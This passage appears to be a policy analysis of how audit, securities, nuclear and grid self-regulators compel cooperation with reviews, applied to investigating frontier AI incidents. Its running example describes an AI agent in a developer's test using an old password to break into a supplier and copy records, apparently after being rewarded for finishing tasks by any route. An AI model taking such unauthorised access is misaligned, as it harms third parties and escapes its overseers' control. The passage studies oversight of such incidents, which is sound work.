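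### How auditors lost the right to review themselves

Until 2002 American auditors largely supervised themselves. The large firms reviewed one another every three years, and in about 25 years no major firm had failed a review. The profession also funded its own oversight board. In 2000 the profession's association refused to pay for the board's special reviews of whether auditors were breaking conflict-of-interest rules.

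The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after misstating its accounts. Within weeks its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that a review by its rival Deloitte had found Andersen's quality controls sound. The review had not covered the Enron audit. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which moved the job of reviewing public companies' auditors to the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC. Public companies, not audit firms, pay most of the board's costs.

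### The consent in section 102

Section 102 of the Act (Title 15 of the U.S. Code) makes it unlawful for a firm to audit a public company without registering with the board. This registration is effectively a license. The board has 45 days to approve a completed application, reject it or ask for more information, and a firm can appeal a rejection to the SEC.

The application must include the firm's signed consent to comply with any request for testimony or documents that the board makes in carrying out its responsibilities. The firm must also agree to obtain similar consents from its "associated persons", broadly its partners and professional staff, and to make those consents a condition of continued employment. It must state that it understands it can keep its registration only if it cooperates and obtains those consents.

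The staff consents are probably the most useful part for an AI law. METR and Redwood could speak only to the employees OpenAI made available. If Larkfield had to collect a consent from each researcher, the reviewers could go straight to the engineer who stopped the test, and she could show her manager that she had no choice about talking to them. The consent probably could not remove her right not to incriminate herself, because the Supreme Court has treated the PCAOB as part of the government for constitutional purposes.

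If somebody breaks the promise, section 105 allows the board to suspend or revoke the firm's registration, bar an individual from working for any registered firm, or impose a lesser sanction. For violations generally, the Act sets maximum fines of $2 million for a firm and $100,000 for an individual. These rise to $15 million and $750,000 for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct, before adjustment for inflation.

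The consent does not stop people from lying. In 2016 the board fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, then its largest penalty, after partners altered audit papers before an inspection and gave false testimony. But the board could punish the obstruction without a criminal case, because the firm and its partners already had a duty to cooperate.

Section 105 lets the board demand testimony and documents from registered firms and their staff, but only request them from the client whose accounts they audited. If the client refuses, the board has to ask the SEC for a subpoena. An AI reviewer would have the same difficulty getting evidence from Larkfield's cloud provider.

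An investigation under section 105 must concern conduct that "may violate" the Act, the board's rules, securities law or professional standards, and Larkfield's break-in might not have violated any rule. If the board does sanction an auditor, an appeal to the SEC suspends the sanction unless the SEC orders otherwise. Disciplinary hearings are private unless the board finds good cause to open them and the parties agree, so the public may learn nothing for years.

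A consent for frontier developers could keep the structure of section 102 and change those points:

> The licensee will preserve records and provide documents, model access and testimony for any review of a reportable incident, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. It will obtain the same promise from employees who build, test or monitor its models. These promises continue to apply to an incident after the license ends or the employee leaves.

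As *Anobile* suggests, this promise would still depend on the statute behind it.

### What happened when China refused

Section 102 had little effect on firms whose governments would not let them cooperate. The PCAOB let foreign firms omit the consent where their own law prohibited it, and for years China blocked the board from inspecting firms that audited US-listed companies. The board could not easily revoke those firms' registrations, because doing so would have left many companies without an auditor.

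Another part of the Act originally treated some firms as having consented to produce their audit papers. In 2010, according to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress replaced this "deemed consent" with a direct requirement that foreign firms produce the papers. Congress apparently saw little value in inferring consent when it could impose the duty itself.

A 2020 law secured access by threatening the auditors' clients, which needed American investors. The law would ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if the board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row, a period Congress later cut to two. In 2022, 20 years after Congress wrote the auditors' consent to inspection into law, China let the board's inspectors examine two firms' work in Hong Kong.

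### The PCAOB in 2026

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves the board's budget and any changes to its auditing standards, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026). Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC has also been able to remove members at will. SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed out the board's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025, according to Ho's *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (2026). House Republicans had tried that year to abolish the board through a budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in the bill.

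The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, took office on February 10 (PCAOB, 2026). He is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the four largest firms that the board inspects. His salary is 52% lower than his predecessor's, and the other members' pay has fallen by 42%, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (2026). At its first open meeting under him, the board asked for comments on its plans for 2026 to 2030, including possible changes to inspections (Wilson, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting*).

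In *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*, the law firm Gunderson Dettmer predicts looser enforcement and a less adversarial relationship with auditors. The firms' signed consents are as binding as before, but the agency that supervises the PCAOB can make it less inclined to use those consents, and nothing in section 102 prevents this.

### Do audit inspections improve audits?

Some of the best evidence comes from countries that blocked inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs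 of manipulating earnings. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, though Lamoreaux tried to account for that.

Inspections reached different audit firms at different times. Using this variation, *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings news after a company's auditor came under inspection. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, though share prices cannot show whether the figures were more reliable.

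Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman's *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) reached a less favorable result. Under the old peer review system, a firm's report affected whether it gained or lost clients. The paper found no such effect for PCAOB inspection reports and concluded that outsiders now knew less about which firms were good. The reason may be the Act's secrecy rule, which keeps the board's criticisms of a firm's quality controls out of the public report if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The reviews themselves may still be better than they were before 2002.

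Inspectors still find many faults. In 39% of the audits that the board examined in 2024, the auditor had signed off without enough evidence, down from 46% the year before. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits should be lower. Firms have also tried to predict which audits it will pick. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included using leaked lists of planned inspections to improve its files beforehand. Such a leak would be less useful to Larkfield, which would already know which incident the reviewers were coming to examine.

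### How FINRA gets answers without a subpoena

Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, the private body in the *Alpine* case. In 2025 it had 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives (FINRA, 2026). Both agree to follow its rules when they register.

FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but its Rule 8210 lets staff demand written answers, sworn testimony and records for an investigation, complaint, examination or disciplinary proceeding. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-11* explains that a member must also produce records held by someone else, such as an outside professional firm, if the member has a right to demand them. A similar rule for AI would cover logs that a cloud company stores for Larkfield, even if the reviewer had no power over the cloud company.

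FINRA is stricter than the PCAOB about foreign law. Its members have registered staff in about 75 countries, some of which restrict answers to overseas regulators, but Rule 8210 makes no exception for these restrictions. An applicant subject to them must show in advance that it will be able to comply with the rule. A developer with a laboratory abroad might have to do the same before it received a license.

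FINRA's *9552. Failure to Provide Information or Keep Information Current* sets the timetable for penalizing firms that don't provide requested information. Suppose FINRA sends a firm notice on March 1 that it has not answered a request. FINRA suspends the firm on March 22 unless it complies or asks for a hearing, which delays the suspension. If the suspended firm has not asked FINRA to lift the suspension by June 1, FINRA automatically expels it.

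A rule change published in the Federal Register (2025) after *Alpine* delays most expulsions until the SEC has finished its review or the deadline for requesting one has passed. A firm that ignored its chance for a hearing gets no delay. This distinction is sensible for AI as well, because it lets Larkfield dispute a demand without giving it any reason to stay silent.

The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) confirms that Rule 8210 also covers former staff over whom FINRA has kept jurisdiction. FINRA generally keeps jurisdiction for two years after they leave the industry. Courts have usually treated FINRA as a private body to which the Fifth Amendment does not apply, so a broker who refuses to answer for fear of prosecution can lose his career, whereas *Spevack* protects a lawyer in the same position from disbarment.

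### How well does FINRA work?

In 2024 FINRA expelled four firms and barred 182 people for all kinds of violations, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2024 and less than a third of the number in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). We cannot tell from the count whether brokers behaved better or FINRA scrutinized them less.

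In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) studied about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA's power to get answers had evidently not kept repeat offenders out. But the economists could do this research only because FINRA makes members' disciplinary records public.

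FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had a worse failure. It owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that, for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The Justice Department and the SEC investigated, and in 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to enforce its own rules. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement, and separated its regulatory staff from those running the market.

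### Nuclear operators review one another

In March 1979, a valve stuck at Three Mile Island and the operators misread the problem, which led to a partial meltdown. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant and operators had made a similar mistake, but no warning about this had reached the staff at Three Mile Island. Later in 1979, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

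Part of INPO's work is to stop such warnings from getting lost. Its event-screening system was designed to sort through several thousand reports a year from American plants, along with reports from abroad, and pass on the important ones. The NRC reviewed and endorsed the system in the early 1980s. It described the screening as too expensive and demanding for one utility to do alone.

INPO also sends a team of its own staff and experts from other companies to each plant roughly every two years. They watch the operators, interview staff and rate the plant. The company's chief executive receives the report, and the heads of the other companies learn how the plant did. A bad rating is embarrassing because these peers understand what it means. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as unusual because the industry oversees INPO but also gives it enough authority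 to press individual members to change.

No law requires an operator to join INPO, and INPO cannot revoke anyone's license. Much of the pressure to join and comply comes from insurance. The NRC requires each reactor owner to carry property insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, writes in the opinion piece *Why is INPO far more effective* that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Owners also have a financial reason to care how others run their plants, because they share liability under the Price-Anderson Act. If one reactor causes very large damage, every reactor owner may have to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor.

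### Does nuclear peer review work without the NRC?

The main study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on interviews and the institute's internal documents, and credits INPO with changing how the industry ran its plants. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. However, Rees could not compare INPO's members with similar companies outside it, because every operator had joined, and the NRC had also tightened its rules after the accident. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits later improvements to INPO, the companies' own safety culture, and the NRC and its focus on risk.

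Rees's account of Peach Bottom is more informative than the trend. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had changed little. Then the NRC shut the plant because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president wrote the company a scathing letter about its management, and within months its two top executives had left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended heavily on the NRC's backing.

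INPO's reviews did not catch everything either. Its teams were evaluating Davis-Besse during the years when acid was eating through the reactor's lid.

The main objection to INPO is its secrecy. A coalition of residents near a New York plant, Retire Nine Mile One, complained to a US senator that the NRC had handed some of its monitoring to INPO, which did not have to share its findings with the NRC and prohibited their release to the public. In practice, NRC inspectors can read many INPO reports at the plants, but the public usually cannot. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had provided voluntarily, partly because INPO might otherwise stop providing them.

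The NRC and INPO still work closely together. They jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States reports to other countries on its nuclear safety. Such cooperation helps the regulator learn what the industry's reviewers know, but it may also make it slower to criticize them.

### The five regimes compared

Medicine has two rows because its licensing boards and hospital committees have separate powers.

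| Regime | Source of the duty | Reviewer | What triggers review | Sanction for refusal | Who supervises the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: licensing | State statute | State medical board | A complaint or mandatory report | Fine, suspension or loss of license | State government and courts |
| Medicine: hospitals | Hospital bylaws | Committee of fellow doctors | A bad outcome or routine check | Loss of privileges | The hospital's governing body |
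| Law | Rules of the state supreme court | Disciplinary office | A complaint, a judge's referral or an overdrawn client account | Suspension or disbarment | State supreme court |
| Auditing | Federal statute and a signed consent | PCAOB | An inspection schedule or a possible violation | Fine, suspension or loss of registration; a bar for individuals | SEC |
| Securities | Compulsory membership and FINRA's rules | FINRA staff | An examination, complaint or investigation | Suspension, then expulsion or a bar | SEC |
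| Nuclear power | Membership of INPO, which the insurer requires | INPO staff and experts from other plants | A visit about every two years | Pressure from other operators; loss of membership and probably of insurance | INPO's own board, with informal NRC monitoring |

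## Would a self-regulatory body work for frontier AI developers?

An industry body could probably investigate AI incidents competently, but only at companies willing to let it in. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning one modeled on FINRA, which nearly every US brokerage firm has to join. A company can train a frontier model without joining such a body.

### What Hassabis proposed

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposed a US standards body for the most capable models. It was published on July 14, 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The body would work under federal oversight, and industry would pay most of its costs so that it could afford first-rate staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives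 of open-source developers. TechCentral, a South African news site, reported that independent experts would hold a majority, but Hassabis did not promise that in the essay.

The body would set test scores above which a model counts as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models with it up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States, wherever the developer was based. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

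Hassabis did not mention incidents. He came closest when he said he expected developers to work with the body on "critical post-release vulnerabilities". Both stages of his plan concern a model's release, so neither would have required anyone to investigate an internal test like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The body could approve Larkfield's agent for sale without learning that the agent had copied a supplier's records.

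The proposal quickly gained support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former lead adviser on AI, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory.

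### From federal oversight to a private plan

Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Kahn adds that the SEC, which supervises FINRA, would have overseen the new body. The White House drafted an executive order. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

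OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had apparently not launched it by early December.

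This version does deal with incidents. The authority would write standards for how developers report them, support outside testing before release, and certify auditors. But Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority's enforcement powers remain unspecified, and none of the published accounts mentions a power to investigate. A reporting standard would set out what Larkfield should put in its notice, but it would not let anyone check the notice against the logs.

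Membership is also unsettled. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers. The planners had considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, but had not approached everyone on their list. If she accepted, METR might need to stay out of reviews the authority commissioned, or at least disclose the connection.

### What the Frontier Model Forum already does

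The industry has had a place to exchange warnings since 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. If Larkfield belonged to the Forum, it could tell the other members that its agent had used an old password, and they could search their own logs the same day. A government board would probably take longer to spread the warning.

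Larkfield would still choose what to tell them. The Forum has no legal power to obtain the logs or interview the engineer, and a warning shared among members does not reach the supplier or the public. According to TechCentral, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum as of July. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organization would help, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new one.

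### How frontier AI compares with the professions

Six features help explain why members of a profession submit to review. Frontier AI has few of them.

| Feature | Where it exists | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many members | Securities, medicine, law | No |
| An agreed body of practice | Auditing, medicine | Only in part |
| Control over entry | All the licensed professions | No |
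| Personal licenses | Medicine, law, securities | No |
| Shared losses when one member fails | Nuclear power | Only loosely |
| A government able to step in | Auditing, securities, nuclear power | Yes, but without a settled procedure |

FINRA can expel a firm and still have more than 3,000 members. If Larkfield and two rivals ran an AI body, only the two rivals would be left to judge an incident at Larkfield. They might exaggerate its faults to win its customers, or excuse them because Larkfield would judge their next incident. Expelling Larkfield could also cost the body a third of its funding. The nuclear institute also has few members, but when its reviews began, most American utilities had regional monopolies and did not compete for the same customers.

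Auditors can compare a colleague's work with detailed standards, but frontier developers mostly write their own safety frameworks. Hassabis expects the tests for models to need updating about every three months. Some common ground is emerging, as CNA reports that the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. Reviewers could already fault Larkfield for leaving a password in an old file, because ordinary security practice forbids it. They would find it harder to judge whether a competent developer would have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any route.

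Hassabis thinks companies will join for the prestige of being a designated frontier lab, but prestige would not attract a developer that expected an embarrassing review. The mandatory stage of his proposal would control who can sell a model in the United States, but not who can train one. As with a license, the body would have little power over a foreign developer that did not need American customers, or over a model whose weights were already public.

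Reactor owners watch one another partly because each may have to help pay for another's accident. Frontier developers have no such arrangement, though they do share some political risk. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies after a series of agent incidents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion blog. But a rival's incident can also be good for business, because a customer who leaves OpenAI after a break-in may go to Anthropic.

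The US government has shown that it can act against a frontier developer. In June 2026 the commerce secretary placed two new Anthropic models under export controls, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide for about two weeks, TechCentral reports. Anthropic complained that the negotiations had no rules or protocol. An export order can stop a company from offering a model, but it does not make the company hand over logs or provide witnesses, and no agency is responsible for stepping in when a developer does not answer an industry body.

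### Licensing people as well as firms

The remaining feature is personal licensing. A firm's license binds the organization, which has the records and can pay large fines, while a personal license binds someone who may have made the decision and stays with them when they change jobs. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes that FINRA licenses individual securities professionals and can punish both them and their employers. Under nuclear law, too, the company holds the reactor's license and the people at the controls need their own. After finding operators asleep at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the company $1.25 million and dozens of operators up to $1,000 each.

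The law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes something similar for AI in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, arguing that engineers should need a license to build commercial AI products and that the profession should write technical standards and discipline its members. She hopes this would let engineers resist employers who put profit ahead of safety. Hassabis's only suggestion about staff is that developers vet key personnel. This would screen people before they start work but would not make them answer to anyone outside the company.

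Licensing every researcher would be premature, because an exam needs an agreed body of knowledge and methods for controlling AI agents change every few months. American licensing boards introduced a professional exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most employers did not require the license, so engineers had little reason to get one. A compulsory AI license would not have that problem, but it could make it easier for a company to blame junior staff. At Larkfield, the engineer who stopped the test might lose her license while the managers who ignored two earlier warnings kept their jobs.

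British banking is a better model. Since 2016, senior bankers have needed a regulator's approval for certain posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. In 2018 regulators imposed a personal fine of £642,430 on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower, though he kept his job.

Under a similar rule, Larkfield might name its head of research as the officer responsible for containing agents. She would have to approve any restart of a test after a security alert and record her reasons. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 without publicly identifying who made the decision, and a rule like this would have given reviewers the officer's name and written reasons. For ordinary staff, signed consents like those audit firms collect would secure cooperation more easily than licenses. An officer could still refuse to incriminate herself,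 so her written reasons might be more useful to reviewers than an interview with her.

### The case for an industry body

An industry body could hire people who understand how frontier models fail. Developers could lend it engineers and give it computing power that a small agency might wait years to buy. Its investigators would also see incidents at several companies. If agents at Larkfield and a rival had both learned to use passwords they came across, the body could look for a common cause in how the two companies trained them, which neither company could do alone.

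A self-regulatory body could also start quickly. The nuclear industry set up its institute in the same year as the Three Mile Island accident, without waiting for Congress. Developers have a common interest in preventing a catastrophe, since one at any company could lead governments to shut down all of them. They would probably tell a trusted industry investigator more about a near miss than they would tell a prosecutor.

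Some supporters of self-regulation also distrust a government regulator. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Recent events at CAISI, the government's AI testing center, support his argument. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice for director because he had worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. A private body would have more control over its staffing, although federal oversight could bring some of the same political pressure.

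### Capture and weak enforcement

The companies that pay for the body could also write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* reports that the French developer Mistral made a similar charge. Cohere and Mistral compete with the companies they criticize, but the criticism could still be correct.

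Industries have captured standards bodies before. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a private fire safety association would approve plastic conduit, so they recruited 230 people to join and vote against it. The plastic product lost narrowly. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the leading steel conduit company was not immune from antitrust liability. If a few AI developers controlled the board of a self-regulatory body, they could control its decisions without recruiting voters.

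For incident review, leniency is probably a bigger danger than hostility to newcomers. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has complained that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA labeled no brokerage "restricted" in the first year it could, although the firm thought at least 13 qualified. The firm advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it may have an interest in finding fault. An AI body without FINRA's federal supervisor and thousands of members would find it harder to punish a company that paid much of its budget.

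### When does cooperation break antitrust law?

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. They argue that customers will get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Dario Amodei had suggested the government issue a "narrow waiver" for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

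A safety motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust liability if they agree to limit competition. An engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because antitrust law does not let competitors restrict competition on the ground that competition is dangerous.

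An agreement to investigate incidents is much easier to defend, because Larkfield and its rivals could still release what they liked when they liked. The risk increases if the same body also coordinates a slowdown, which Hassabis suggested it might do in an emergency. Incident reviewers should therefore work separately from anyone negotiating the pace of development, and should not share one developer's release plans with another.

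A self-regulatory body that punishes a company also risks breaking antitrust law. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private wire connections to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who was not a member, and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that this violated antitrust law because the exchange had given him no notice or hearing. It also suggested that the result might be different if a government agency could review such decisions. Government supervision could therefore protect a self-regulatory body for AI developers from antitrust liability, as well as protect the companies it disciplines.

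The White House Accord may already give its signatories some protection from antitrust law, because they promise in it to meet regularly on safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this promise could matter more than the accord's others if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted. But the president cannot repeal antitrust law by signing an accord, and private plaintiffs can sue even if the government approves of the meetings, so only Congress could give the companies a dependable exemption.

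### Those who want an agency instead

Amodei wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called self-policing "no substitute for hard law" in Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said international financial standards bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, TechCentral reports.

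A government agency would be better able to enforce cooperation than an industry body, because it could compel a company that never joined the body and would not depend on that company for money. But the agency would not have to do all the investigating itself. With a small staff, it could enforce the duty to cooperate and leave most of the technical work to a body with more engineers.

### Which public powers would make its reviews compulsory?

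The American electricity industry has moved from voluntary to enforceable standards. After a blackout in 1965, utilities set up a body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose standards were voluntary. In August 2003, a much larger blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had broken NERC's rules, but NERC could not penalize it.

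Congress made the standards mandatory in 2005. NERC still writes them, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them and can review penalties. The standards bind every user, owner and operator of the main power grid, including companies that have not joined NERC. Federal regulations also require all of them to supply the information that NERC and FERC need. When power plants failed during a severe freeze in Texas and nearby states in February 2021, FERC and NERC staff investigated together and published the causes nine months later.

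An AI body would need less than NERC has, because it would only have to investigate incidents. Three public powers would probably be enough:

1. **A duty on every large developer.** Congress would require developers above a set size to report listed incidents, preserve the evidence and cooperate with reviewers, whether or not they had joined the body. Otherwise Larkfield could avoid a review by resigning.
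2. **An enforceable order.** If Larkfield refused a request, an agency would decide whether the reviewers needed the material and could ask a court to compel Larkfield to provide it. Fines would begin only after Larkfield had had a chance to object.
3. **Control over the reviewers.** The agency would approve the body's rules and investigators, receive each report before the developer could edit it, and open a review itself if the body declined to. This would stop rivals from sparing one another, and it would help answer the objection that Congress had handed public power to a private group.

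Congress could grant all three without requiring developers to get a license, have models approved before release or join the body. The agency might need only a few dozen lawyers and engineers, since the body would supply most of the investigators. But the government would have to pay the agency's staff, because an official who depended on Larkfield's fees might hesitate to overrule a body funded by the same fees.
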